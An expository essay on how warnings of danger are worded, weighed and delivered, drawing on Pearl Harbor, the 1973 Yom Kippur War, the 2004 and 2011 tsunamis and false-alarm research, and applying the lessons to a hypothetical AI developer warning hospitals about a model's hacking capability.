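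Facts whose meaning seemed obvious to the sender caused similar trouble. In the first week of December the Navy told Kimmel that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes. Officers in Washington took this as a sure sign of war and assumed that Kimmel would too. Kimmel did not think the news vital and did not pass it to Short, who later said that it would have affected him more than anything else. The congressional committee that investigated the attack recommended that commanders receive crucial intelligence together with "the best estimate of its significance", according to the Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), a digest of the committee's report.

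### The morning of 7 December

At 7:02 a.m. two Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar set in the north of Oahu when they detected a large flight of aircraft more than 130 miles away. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* recounts that they telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, but the staff who plotted such reports had left a few minutes earlier. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was new to the centre and there to train. He knew that American B-17 bombers were on their way from the mainland, assumed the radar had detected them, and told the privates not to worry. The bombing began less than an hour after the privates first detected the aircraft.

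The National Park Service's *Opana Radar Site*, a nomination for landmark status, calls this a failure of organisation more than of technology, because the radar worked but nobody could assess the report and get it to a commander. The message of 27 November probably contributed too. The Army inquiry thought the centre's staff would have interpreted the contact very differently if they had known how close war was. They did not know, perhaps because Short took too strict a view of the order to tell only essential officers.

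By then, a last warning was on its way from Washington. American codebreakers had read Japan's instruction to its embassy to deliver a final diplomatic note at 1 p.m., which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. Marshall wanted to alert the Pacific commands. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, at first thought that another warning would only confuse them. Marshall wrote one anyway. He told the commanders that "just what significance the hour set may have we do not know", but that they should "be on alert accordingly".

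The Army's radio could not reach Honolulu, so a signals officer sent Marshall's message by commercial telegraph. It arrived in the city at 7:33, about 22 minutes before the attack on the harbour, but a messenger did not deliver it to Short's headquarters until 11:45. His staff had the decoded text just before 3 p.m. Short said that a telephone call would have given him time to get planes into the air. He may be right, but Marshall's message added only a specific hour, and its instructions were no more definite than those sent on 27 November.

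The attack killed 2,403 Americans. Twenty-seven of the Army's 31 anti-aircraft batteries were not in position when it started. Dorn concludes that better choices in Hawaii might not have prevented the attack but could have made the disaster smaller.

### Signals, noise and precision

The best-known explanation of the surprise comes from *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation. She called evidence that points to a particular danger a *signal*, and the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it *noise*. In her account, the United States had plenty of signals before the attack, but they only became easy to pick out afterwards, when everyone knew which ones mattered.

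There was a lot of noise, and witnesses told the congressional committee that very little of the available intelligence pointed to Pearl Harbor. For much of 1941, Army and Navy staffs expected Japan to attack Siberia. In mid-October the Navy warned Hawaii that Japan might attack the United States, but within days the Army sent word that "no abrupt change in Japanese foreign policy appears imminent". In a video for the Hoover Institution, Amy Zegart also counts false alarms about Pearl Harbor itself as noise. Decision analysts have since used this evidence to build a probability model and study when leaders should have acted.

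In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, who prefers tactical to strategic warnings, disputes the diagnosis. He argues that prevention needs both precise intelligence and leaders receptive to it, and that the United States had neither before Pearl Harbor. It had both six months later, when Navy codebreakers worked out that Japan's next target was Midway and roughly when the attack would come, and Kimmel's successor, Admiral Chester Nimitz, believed them and set an ambush.

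Wohlstetter and Dahl disagree about what was missing. Wohlstetter argues that the relevant evidence was there but people could not pick it out, and that because this will often happen, defences should not depend on a clear warning. Dahl thinks the evidence was never good enough and that agencies should put their effort into collecting better evidence. The congressional committee was closer to Wohlstetter on the evidence but less forgiving. It held that with more imagination someone should have identified Pearl Harbor as a likely target. Its strongest evidence was an intercepted order from Tokyo for reports, at least twice a week, on the ships in harbour. But a navy might want that information for many reasons, so Dahl seems to have the better case on this point.

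The radar contact shows why he needs both conditions. It gave the position and course of the attacking planes, which is about as precise as a warning can be, but it reached someone who had no reason to believe it. The Cipher Brief's essay on failed warnings emphasizes the recipient even more. Its author led a corporate intelligence team that predicted the date of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to within a day. The company moved its people in time, while governments with equally good warnings did not take their strongest measures until the invasion had begun.

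A specific warning can also mislead. Stark's list of targets was partly correct, since Japan did attack the Philippines, but it encouraged Kimmel and Short to think that Hawaii was safe. A sender who names the most likely victims should add that others may be at risk.

### What people need to be told

Most research on the wording of warnings concerns members of the public facing floods, storms or chemical spills, rather than generals. In a 1990 review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen examined more than 200 studies of warnings and concluded that a warning's content and style strongly affect whether people heed it. They said a message should cover five things: the hazard, the place, the time, the source and what to do.

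The message to Short came from an authoritative source, Marshall, but its other four elements were weak. It described the hazard as "hostile action" and the time as "any moment", specified no place, and largely left the choice of action to Short.

Mileti and Sorensen also rejected the common belief that a warning should be as short as possible. People who receive a bare alert tend to look for confirmation and more detail before they act. This search, which researchers call *milling*, uses up lead time. Mileti later worked with colleagues on experiments for the University of Maryland's START centre, because American phone alerts were then limited to 90 characters. Volunteers read alerts of 90 to 1,380 characters about an imagined nuclear explosion. They understood the longest version better than the 90-character one, and were less inclined to mill after reading it. In 2016 the US telecommunications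 regulator decided to raise the limit to 360.

A hospital engineer has more time to read a warning than a frightened householder does. But if the message leaves out which product is at risk or what to do about it, the engineer will also delay acting to look for that information, and may have to seek it through a government office that doesn't have it either.

### Forecasting what the storm will do

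Weather services used to warn mainly about the weather itself, such as winds above a certain speed. In *impact-based forecasting*, they also describe its likely effects, like fallen trees and power cuts. The US National Weather Service began testing these warnings for tornadoes in 2012, the year after a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri.

Tests of this approach have given mixed results. Mark Casteel, a psychologist, asked volunteers to play the manager of a factory in the path of a tornado. Those who read impact-based warnings were more likely to decide to shelter. Sally Potter and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in New Zealand about an imagined storm. Describing the impacts made people more concerned and helped them understand the threat, but did not make them more likely to say they would take protective action. In an American survey experiment by Joseph Ripberger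 and colleagues, people were generally more willing to protect themselves when the warning predicted more severe damage. But the most extreme descriptions also made more of them say they would leave home, which can be more dangerous than sheltering when a tornado is close.

All three studies measured what people said they would do in an imagined emergency, so they are weak evidence about behaviour in a real one. They do suggest that describing the consequences of a threat is better at making people take it seriously than at getting them to respond correctly, so the sender should also state what action to take.

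### From a test score to a consequence

Developers usually describe dangerous capabilities the way weather services used to describe wind. Suppose the company whose model can break into hospital records software writes to the government in March, "The model succeeds on 75% of our exploit-development tasks, compared with 31% for its predecessor." An expert might find this alarming, but a hospital's security team could not tell from it whether their hospital was at risk, just as Kimmel could not tell what the burned codes meant for Hawaii.

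The same finding, rewritten for the people who have to defend the hospitals, might read:

> To security teams at hospitals running version 6 of the records software: after we release our new model on 12 May, a person with little training could use it to break into your records server if the server accepts connections from the internet. In our tests the model got in on 15 of 20 attempts. An intruder could lock your staff out of medication and allergy records. No patch exists yet. Before 12 May, block internet connections to the server and check that your wards can work from paper for two days. Tell us by 20 April what you have done. We have not tested other records software, which may be just as vulnerable.

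The message still includes the test result as evidence for the claim about the server. Its last sentence guards against the mistake in Stark's list. The request for a reply is useful only if someone at the company or the agency reads the answers and questions any hospital that has prepared for the wrong thing. The company should tell the software's maker first and keep the message away from attackers. A full notice to the government would need to contain more than this message does.

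The company could not write even this much alone. Its testers know what the model did to a server in a laboratory, but they probably don't know how many hospitals leave the same server software open to the internet, or how long a ward can work from paper records. The software's maker and the hospitals know those things, so someone has to ask them before the warning goes out.

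## When an uncertain warning justifies action

A hospital that receives a clear warning still has to decide whether to spend money responding to it. The warning may be wrong, and disconnecting a records server makes extra work for the wards whether or not anyone attacks it. In 1973 Israel's leaders faced a similar decision with far more at stake. They had plenty of evidence that Egypt and Syria were preparing for war, but calling up the reserves was expensive and disruptive, so they waited until they were nearly certain, only hours before the war began.

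### The conception and the promise of 48 hours

Israel had taken the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967. It held the new front lines with a small regular army and planned to reinforce them with reservists before any major war, which could only work if it had enough notice.

Military intelligence was confident that it would. Its analysts held a belief that became known as "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, summarised it as the belief that Egypt would not attack until its air force could strike deep inside Israel, especially at airfields, and that Syria would attack only together with Egypt. But President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had planned a smaller war that did not require long-range bombers. His army would cross the Suez Canal under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles and seize a strip about ten kilometres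 deep. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, watched Egypt's airfields for signs of a bombing campaign while more important preparations went on elsewhere.

Zeira had also assured the army that he would detect any plan for all-out war in time for an orderly call-up of reserves. Israel's leaders were sure they would have at least 48 hours' notice, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Missing Signal*. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, yet the army had built its defence plans on it and had no detailed plan for the regular troops to hold both fronts alone.

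The promise of a clear warning probably did more damage than the conception. Someone who expects a clear warning later has little reason to fund a response to an unclear one now, because waiting seems harmless.

### The alert of May 1973

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, began preparing the army for war, in an alert called Blue-White. Zeira disagreed, saying the Arab states knew they were not ready for war. Shortly afterwards the Egyptian army stood down.

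Zeira was right that the alarm was false, but for the wrong reason, because Sadat had intended to fight in May. QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025) attributes the delay to Syria's president, Hafez Assad, who wanted a few months to absorb new Soviet weapons. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020) attributes it to Soviet pressure. Neither explanation supports the lesson Israeli officials drew, that the conception had passed a test.

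The costly alert also gave Zeira's opinion more weight. Insiders praised him for staying calm, and Dayan and Elazar became reluctant to challenge him. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) reports that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Betts heard this from one scholar, Michael Handel, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with what happened in October.

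### The last days before the war

Israel received 11 warnings of war from foreign sources in September. On the 25th, King Hussein of Jordan secretly flew in to tell Prime Minister Golda Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Egypt hid its build-up inside an annual exercise, and on 4 October it appeared to send thousands of reservists home.

On 5 October military intelligence circulated a long list of signs that the Egyptian and Syrian armies were ready to attack, but still rated the probability of war as low. The leaders who read the list did not know that five of the six senior analysts who covered the two countries thought war was certain or highly likely.

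Zeira seems to have thought that avoiding needless alarm was part of his job. The Jewish Chronicle quotes him telling a colleague that military intelligence should "safeguard the nation's nerves" and not undermine the economy. Those are reasonable concerns for a prime minister, but they don't affect whether Egypt will attack. If an analyst lowers the estimated chance of an attack because a false alarm would be expensive, and the prime minister then weighs that expense too, they have counted it twice.

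Elazar's deputy, General Israel Tal, separated the two questions better. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* recounts that he told Elazar that calling up the reserves would waste money and spoil people's holidays if no war came, which would be a shame, but that doing nothing would be a disaster if war did come. Elazar took some of the cheaper precautions. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front line, and Shmuel Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, credits him with a clear approach to managing risk for doing so. But Elazar did not call up the reserves.

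That night Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat who spied for Israel, met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London. Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior* contains his report that Egypt and Syria would attack on 6 October "towards evening". He put the chances at 99 percent, allowing for Sadat changing his mind. He also suggested that Israel could perhaps prevent the war by broadcasting what it knew, to show the Egyptians they had lost the element of surprise. A broadcast would have cost much less than a call-up, though it might have put the source at risk.

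Meir heard the news just before 4 a.m. and met her advisers at about 8 a.m. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* describes the argument. Elazar wanted an extensive mobilisation and an air strike on Syria before it could attack. Dayan wanted only a partial mobilisation and opposed the strike. Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves because she wanted Israel to be in the best possible position if war came. But she refused the strike because she expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support, and Israel might lose both if it seemed to have started the war. Accounts differ on how many reservists she called up. The Agranat Commission describes a full mobilisation, while Copple and Jewish Virtual Library call it partial.

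The attack began at about 2 p.m., four hours earlier than the army expected. That evening Dayan explained on television that Israel had not mobilised before it was certain that war would break out. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died before the ceasefire.

### What the Agranat Commission and Bar-Joseph found

The commission blamed Zeira and his head of research, Brigadier General Arye Shalev, most heavily. They had explained away the warnings because they clung to the conception. Theirs was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence, so no rival estimate reached the cabinet. The commission recommended that both men and Elazar be removed from their posts, but it found that Dayan had no duty to order more than his generals advised, and it praised Meir's decision to mobilise. The public judged the politicians more harshly. Israel Ministry of Defense's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*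 records that Meir's government resigned in April 1974 amid an outcry over how much of the blame had fallen on the army.

The commission held that Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of the week, simply to keep Israel's forces in proportion to those facing them. It also held that by the morning of 5 October he should have recommended an extensive one, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. A decision to wait can therefore be wrong even when the intelligence is inconclusive.

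Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, instead emphasises Israel's secret listening devices, the "special means of collection", which its leaders regarded as a kind of insurance policy against surprise. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* explains that from June 1973 the army used them only intermittently, because it feared Egypt would find them, and that only Zeira could order them switched on. In *The "Special Means of Collection"*, Bar-Joseph (2013) argues from declassified documents that the leaders were mistaken about whether the devices were working. He thinks this explains why they had so much information and still mobilised so late.

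His explanation is plausible because a device's silence is evidence against war only if the device is switched on and working. An official makes the same mistake by being reassured by a lack of alarming test results for an AI model without checking that anyone ran the tests.

It is less clear who caused the misunderstanding. The commission suspected that Zeira had misled his superiors, and Zeira called the accusations baseless. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, has since re-examined the evidence on whether Zeira did so deliberately. Politics may also have played a part. Kalman and Di-Nur cite Bar-Joseph's finding that Dayan feared the consequences for himself and his party if they called people up in the middle of Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and no war came.

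### How likely is likely enough

Tal's argument can be made exact. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens and nobody has prepared, C the cost of a protective step, and r the share of the loss that the step avoids. Without the step, the expected loss is pL. With it, the recipient pays C for certain and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − r)L. The step is worth taking if C + p(1 − r)L is less than pL, which simplifies to:

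p > C/(rL)

Meteorologists call a simpler version of this the cost–loss model and use it to work out, for example, when a farmer should pay to protect an orchard from frost. C must include all of the step's expenses and harmful side effects, such as delayed treatment in a hospital or the chance that a mobilisation provokes the enemy.

In these terms, Tal thought C was tiny compared with rL. If a call-up cost a hundredth as much as the losses it would prevent, it was worth ordering at any probability of war above 1%. Nobody has reliable figures for 1973, but a "low" probability could easily have been high enough. Meir needed to know whether war was likely enough to justify a particular precaution, but Zeira's analysts were estimating whether it was likely.

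The rule also helps explain why Meir accepted one of Elazar's proposals and rejected the other on the same morning. Both rested on the same near-certain warning. But she judged that the strike could cost Israel its main ally, so even a 99 percent chance of war did not justify it.

In an invented example using the hospital records software, officials put the chance of a major attack on hospitals at 5% before the developer's warning. The developer's tests raise an alarm in 80% of cases where an attack is coming (the hit rate) and in 20% of cases where none is (the false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve an attack, and the tests would raise an alarm in 40 of them. They would also raise an alarm in 190 of the 950 cases without an attack. Only 40 of the 230 alarms would be correct, so a warning raises the probability of an attack from 5% to about 17%.

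An unprotected attack would cost $1 billion. Officials are considering two steps:

| Step | Cost | Loss avoided if the attack comes | Probability needed | Expected net gain at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block internet connections to the server and practise working from paper | $20 million | 40%, or $400 million | 5% | About $50 million |
| Replace the records system | $200 million | 80%, or $800 million | 25% | A loss of about $61 million |

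It is right to take the less demanding step every time, even though more than four in five of these warnings are false alarms. The more demanding step is not yet justified.

A second warning from an independent test with the same accuracy would raise the probability to about 46%, enough to justify replacing the system. Independence matters because 11 foreign warnings are much weaker evidence than they seem if several come from the same source. Blocking connections also reduces the benefit of replacing the system. If the hospitals have already blocked theirs, only $600 million of the expected damage remains. If replacement would avoid 80% of that, the probability needed to justify it is about 42%, up from 25%.

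Real officials' estimates would be less precise than these, but the rule is useful even with rough numbers. If one official puts the chance of an attack at 10% and another puts it at 40%, they can still agree to block the connections, because both estimates are well above 5%. They need to resolve their disagreement only for the expensive step, and then they know what further evidence to look for.

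The rule is harder to apply when inaction would mostly harm people other than the person deciding. Dayan would have suffered politically for a needless call-up, while soldiers would have suffered most of the harm from a missed attack. A hospital manager has a similar incentive, because the cost of disconnecting a server comes out of this year's budget and patients bear much of the harm from a breach. A government can change this incentive by paying for precautions or by promising not to blame people for sensible ones that turn out to be unnecessary.

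### When to stop waiting

In the hospital example, officials could wait for the second test before replacing the system. Waiting may improve the estimate of p, but it also reduces r, because less time remains to do the work.

In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2016), decision analysts David Blum and Elisabeth Paté-Cornell model how an analyst who sees a stream of signals should decide whether to alert a leader now or wait for more. The analyst assigns prior probabilities to several scenarios, including no attack, and updates them with each signal, accounting for any dependence between signals. The decision also depends on how fast the crisis is changing, how long a response would take, and how the leader would weigh a false alarm against a missed attack. The analyst should warn once the expected harm from losing more response time outweighs the value of what the next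 signal might reveal.

Blum and Paté-Cornell applied the model to Pearl Harbor and found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information. An attack would have been serious enough that leaders might have wanted to know about it even when its probability was fairly low. They knew which attack to model, which no analyst did in 1941, so their result is stronger evidence that the method can work than that it would have worked in 1941.

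Ignoring the cheap step, suppose that officials in the invented example can run the second test before deciding whether to replace the system. There is about a 30% chance that it will also raise an alarm. If it does, and there is still time to do the whole job, replacing the system has an expected net gain of about $166 million. The option to wait is therefore worth about $50 million on average, whereas acting now has an expected loss. But if the delay means that the same money avoids only 40% of the loss, the probability needed to justify replacing the system rises to 50%, and even two alarms would not be enough. In that case, the officials should not run the test unless they can find a quicker or cheaper step.

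Copple criticizes a more extreme form of waiting. American military planners distinguish *ambiguous warning*, when an adversary is visibly preparing but its intentions are unclear, from *unambiguous warning*, when war is clearly about to start. Copple's article, in a US Army War College journal, opens with a meeting at which officers tried to define unambiguous warning for a war plan. After more than 90 minutes, they disagreed more than when they began. Copple argues that planners have come to treat unambiguous warning as certain to arrive in time, and that they should instead base their plans on ambiguous warning, using an adversary's posture and readiness to fight.

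The Yom Kippur War supports this argument because Egypt kept Israel in doubt until the last two days without hiding everything. Its annual exercises and returning reservists provided enough innocent explanations. An adversary who knows what evidence its opponent is waiting for can avoid producing it. A warning can seem ambiguous even without such deception, as the French and German governments' doubts about the invasion of Ukraine showed.

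However, Copple's two main cases are both disasters, and Copple does not count the occasions when a government waited for better evidence and benefited from waiting. An army that mobilised on every ambiguous warning would exhaust itself. The recommendation works best combined with the rule for acting, so that ambiguous warnings lead to cheap precautions and stronger warnings lead to expensive measures. In cybersecurity, an unambiguous warning often comes only after an attacker has broken into a target such as a hospital.

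### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Acting on warnings that are usually wrong will expose people to many false alarms. They may then respond less to the next warning, and a careful planner should include that damage in C. Paté-Cornell included this effect in a 1986 model of warning systems, in which people's memory of earlier alerts influenced how they responded to new ones. Evidence on the size of the effect is mixed and comes mostly from weather warnings.

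*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the strongest evidence that false alarms do harm. It compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other influences on casualties, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The study measured real casualties rather than what people said they would do, but it could not observe whether the victims had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that the study did not measure.

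JungKyu Lim and colleagues found no such effect in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They ran four surveys with a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three in four tornado warnings there are false alarms, as in the rest of the country. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took protective action. People did not know the share, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they are. Surprisingly, people who believed there were more false alarms were more likely to say they took shelter. An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about false alarms did not match the record. But in that survey, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves.

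There is little sign that false alarms make people less likely to evacuate for later hurricanes. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents in the Carolinas in 1996, when officials ordered evacuations for two hurricanes within about two months. They found that an unnecessary first evacuation had little influence on whether people left for the second hurricane.

Laboratory experiments measure behaviour more directly, though with low stakes. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked volunteers to decide each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. The volunteers followed a computer aid's advice somewhat less when it produced more false alarms, but modest changes in the false-alarm rate made little difference. Giving them the probability of freezing did more to improve both their trust in the advice and the quality of their decisions. False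 alarms had a much stronger effect in a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, in which alarms interrupted students working on another task. About nine in ten students responded at roughly the rate at which alarms were genuine, answering about half of them when half were real.

Those students were not following the rule for acting, which required them to answer every alarm if the stakes were high enough and none otherwise. But a hospital security team that receives alerts every day is probably more like them than like a family that hears a tornado siren twice a year. On this evidence, false alarms do harm, particularly when people receive many of them, but not enough to justify withholding a warning that passes the test. Stating the probability should help, since someone told there was a 17% chance of an attack has less reason to feel deceived when none comes.

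Marwan's record also shows that a source can still be believed after false alarms. Israel National News' *Yom Kippur War* reports that he had warned of attacks that did not happen, and Zeira suspected him of being a double agent. But his handlers took the October warning seriously because he asked to meet the head of the Mossad in person, which he had not done with earlier warnings.

### Unavoidable failures and over-reaction

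No rule can prevent every surprise. In the 1978 article, Betts argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous, leaders have conflicting aims, and organisations gradually abandon the reforms they adopt after a disaster. The usual remedies also cause problems. Assuming the worst, for instance, would require Israel to mobilise for every Egyptian exercise, and people soon learn to ignore an official devil's advocate who always predicts war. After 1973, Israel adopted reforms to encourage dissent among its analysts, but Copple points out that similar failings recurred before the Hamas attack fifty years later.

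Betts still held this view in 2007, when he wrote in a book that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", a line the Federation of American Scientists quotes. *Enemies of Intelligence*, the CIA's review of the book, says he wants policymakers to accept that disasters will occasionally happen.

This means that some protection has to work without any warning, though officials have also used it as an excuse. The Agranat Commission complained that the regular army had no plan to hold the line alone, and that complaint would have been fair even if Zeira had been an excellent analyst. Likewise, a hospital that can run from paper records for two days is safer from attacks that no developer predicts.

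Over-reaction is an error of judgement too, and it comes from getting the same quantities wrong in the other direction. Studying disasters can also obscure this by making every failure look like a failure to act. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the World Health Organization was right about how widely the virus would spread, but was slow to recognise and explain that it was no more lethal than ordinary flu, so many governments overestimated L and did more than they needed to.

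When an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010, European aviation authorities underestimated or ignored C. They followed long-standing guidance that aircraft should avoid volcanic ash at any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80%, disrupting the journeys of ten million passengers, and the industry lost over $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, the authorities switched to zones based on ash concentration, and flights gradually resumed. The people who closed the airspace were responsible for safety and did not pay for the cancelled flights, so their incentive was the opposite of Dayan's.

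Over-reaction is also hard to identify afterwards, because a successful precaution can look like a needless one. Betts quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's point that if analysts predict an attack and the enemy calls it off because it has lost surprise, their success makes the prediction look false. If hospitals block their connections and no attack follows, nobody may ever learn whether the attackers gave up or never existed. It is fairer to judge officials by whether the probability they had at the time was high enough to justify what they did, and whether they stopped when the evidence changed, than by the outcome alone.

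## Getting the warning to those who can act

Officials who decide a warning justifies action still have to get it to people who can act, and they may not know who those people are. In December 2004 scientists in Hawaii detected an earthquake off Sumatra within minutes. The tsunami it caused took up to seven hours to cross the Indian Ocean and became the deadliest on record, partly because the scientists had almost nobody to call.

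### The Indian Ocean, 26 December 2004

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center watched for tsunamis in the Pacific, but nobody did the same for the Indian Ocean. NOAA, the US government's ocean and weather agency, ran the centre and later published a timeline based partly on phone records (NOAA, 2004). The first seismic signals set off the centre's alarms eight minutes after the earthquake. Staff estimated its magnitude at about 8.0, but it was about 9.0, which releases roughly 30 times as much energy.

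Fifteen minutes after the earthquake, the centre sent members of the Pacific warning system a bulletin saying, correctly, that there was no threat to Pacific coasts. Staff also phoned the four offices on their standard list: Hawaii's civil defence, the US Pacific Command, the Navy in Hawaii and an international tsunami information centre. About 50 minutes later they raised their estimate of the magnitude to 8.5 and added that there might be a tsunami near the epicentre. They had no buoys in the Indian Ocean with which to check. They rang Australia's weather bureau, found the line busy and tried the country's emergency agency, which already knew about the earthquake.

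More than four hours after the earthquake, the centre learned from an online Reuters story that there had been a destructive tsunami. The only sea-level reading it could get from the Indian Ocean, half a metre at the Cocos Islands, arrived 13 minutes later. NOAA was still verifying the arrival times below when it published them.

| Coast | First waves after the earthquake | What the centre had done by then |
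|---|---|---|
| Northern Sumatra and the Nicobar Islands | 16 minutes | Told Pacific countries that they were safe |
| Sri Lanka, India and Thailand | 1 hour 46 minutes | Mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre; phoned Australia |
| Maldives | 3 hours 31 minutes | Sent no further warning |
| Madagascar and north-east Africa | About 7 hours 15 minutes | Was joining a conference call with US embassies in Madagascar and Mauritius |

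No warning from the centre in Hawaii could have reached northern Sumatra in time. But Sri Lanka, India and Thailand had an hour and a half after the first bulletin, and the Maldives had more than three hours, which is long enough for most people to walk away from a beach. Smith (2006), in *Extreme Waves*, explains that the centre had no established way of notifying these countries, although experts had recommended a warning system for the region.

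The oceanographer Tad Murty blamed the countries instead, saying in the Los Angeles Times' *Across the Globe, a Warning Sounded* that the centre's staff "tried to raise the alarm every possible way" and that nobody really responded. The timeline gives little support for this, as it lists no call to the governments of Indonesia, Sri Lanka, India or Thailand before the waves arrived. The first contact with Sri Lanka that it lists came six hours after the earthquake, when a navy commander rang the centre to ask about further waves. Fifteen minutes later, the American ambassador to Sri Lanka called to set up a contact point for future warnings.

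*Warning for the 26 December 2004 tsunamis* concludes that the staff did as much as was feasible that day and that nobody could reasonably have expected an effective warning with the procedures then in place. That is probably fair to the people on duty, but it means the failure happened earlier. NOAA notes that people had been raising the need for warning programmes outside the Pacific since 1985, "with little result". It says Indian Ocean countries have since set up national centres that receive messages, assess the threat and issue their own warnings.

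### Simeulue

The Indonesian island of Simeulue is about 40 kilometres from the epicentre, so it had even less time than most of Sumatra. The tsunami killed more than 250,000 people, but only seven of the island's roughly 83,000 inhabitants, according to *Traditional knowledge can save lives when disaster strikes*, an article from the United Nations disaster office (UNDRR). *How an oral history saved thousands on Indonesia's Simeulue Island* (McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues, 2006) reports that waves more than 10 metres high struck Langi, a village in the north, less than ten minutes after the shaking stopped. The waves demolished the village, which had no official warning system, but nobody there died. A member of the survey team had expected to find the same losses as in Sumatra, according to their account published by the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2024).

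The islanders have their own word for a tsunami, *smong*, and their stories about one in 1907 teach people to run to the hills after a long earthquake. The shaking was the trigger, and every adult was responsible for acting on it. The Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, an Australian research centre, contrasts their behaviour with the common habit of waiting to see what happens. The parts of the island that the earthquake lifted by almost a metre were among the worst hit, although some survivors thought the uplift had saved their lives.

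Running uphill also takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if most long earthquakes bring no wave. The islanders were lucky to have hills nearby and to feel the earthquake before the wave arrived. A hospital gets no such warning when a developer finishes training a model that can break into its records, so it depends on someone telling it.

### Correcting a first message

Japan had a far better warning system than the Indian Ocean when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off its north-east coast at 14:46 on 11 March 2011. Three minutes later, the government's weather service issued a tsunami warning that forecast waves of six metres in Miyagi prefecture and three metres in Iwate and Fukushima. In Iwate, two gauges recorded waves of more than eight metres before they stopped working, and later surveys near one of them found traces of a wave up to 16 metres high. Around 20,000 people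 died or went missing.

The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) attributes the mistake to the agency's quick method, which measures short-period seismic waves. These waves are hardly any larger in a magnitude 9 earthquake than in a magnitude 8 one, and the method gave a magnitude of 7.9. Staff had no reason to doubt this, since researchers had predicted a magnitude 7 to 8 earthquake in the area. Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* adds that the earthquake continued for more than two minutes after the computers took their readings. A slower, more accurate method should have given an answer after 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the instruments it needed.

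At about 15:10 a buoy ten kilometres offshore recorded a sudden rise in sea level. Four minutes later the agency raised its forecast to more than ten metres for Miyagi and six metres for the other two prefectures. At 15:30 it extended the forecast of more than ten metres to a much longer stretch of coast, including the other two prefectures.

The agency later concluded that its first figures may have persuaded some people that the seawalls would protect them. It had also announced early measurements as they came in, such as a wave of 0.2 metres, which may have led people to delay or stop evacuating. A correction could not help everyone who had been misled. Lies (2016), in a Reuters report, notes that warnings in 2011 went out mostly through television, radio and city officials, so a family could easily hear the first warning and then lose its electricity before the second.

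In 2013 the agency changed its system on the assumption that some people will hear only the first message. When an earthquake may be larger than it seems, the agency now assumes the largest one expected in that area. In the first warning, it describes the tsunami's height only as "Huge" or "High", and may compare the coming tsunami to the one in 2011. About 15 minutes later it gives figures, using the top of each range, so a forecast of three to five metres becomes "5 m". While a major warning is in force, it describes small early waves only as "Currently Observing".

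Lies reports that when another earthquake struck the same area in November 2016, coastal residents evacuated well before the waves arrived. This was a mild test, because the waves were much smaller and the earthquake, at magnitude 7.4, was below the level at which the agency normally uses the new words.

The change means more false alarms but fewer dangerous underestimates. This is sensible when a second message may not arrive, because people who have gone to high ground can come back down, but those who stayed home because of a low forecast may be impossible to reach.

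AI developers often continue testing after their first notice, and later results may affect recipients whom the first one didn't. Suppose a developer reports in March that its model can break into version 6 of a hospital records program. Hospitals running version 5 file the notice away. In April the developer finds that version 5 is vulnerable too, but those hospitals have little reason to open a second message about the program. The developer could reduce this risk by saying in the March notice when it will report its next results, and it should send any correction to everyone who received the original.

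Officials can also update a warning without telling the people who rely on it. CISA keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025 it marked 59 existing entries as linked to ransomware without notifying anyone of the change, according to The Biggish's *CISA silently flagged 59 ransomware bugs in 2025 without alerting defenders*, which relays research by the security company GreyNoise. A security team that had read one of these entries only when it first appeared would not have known that the flaw had become more urgent.

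### Heartbleed

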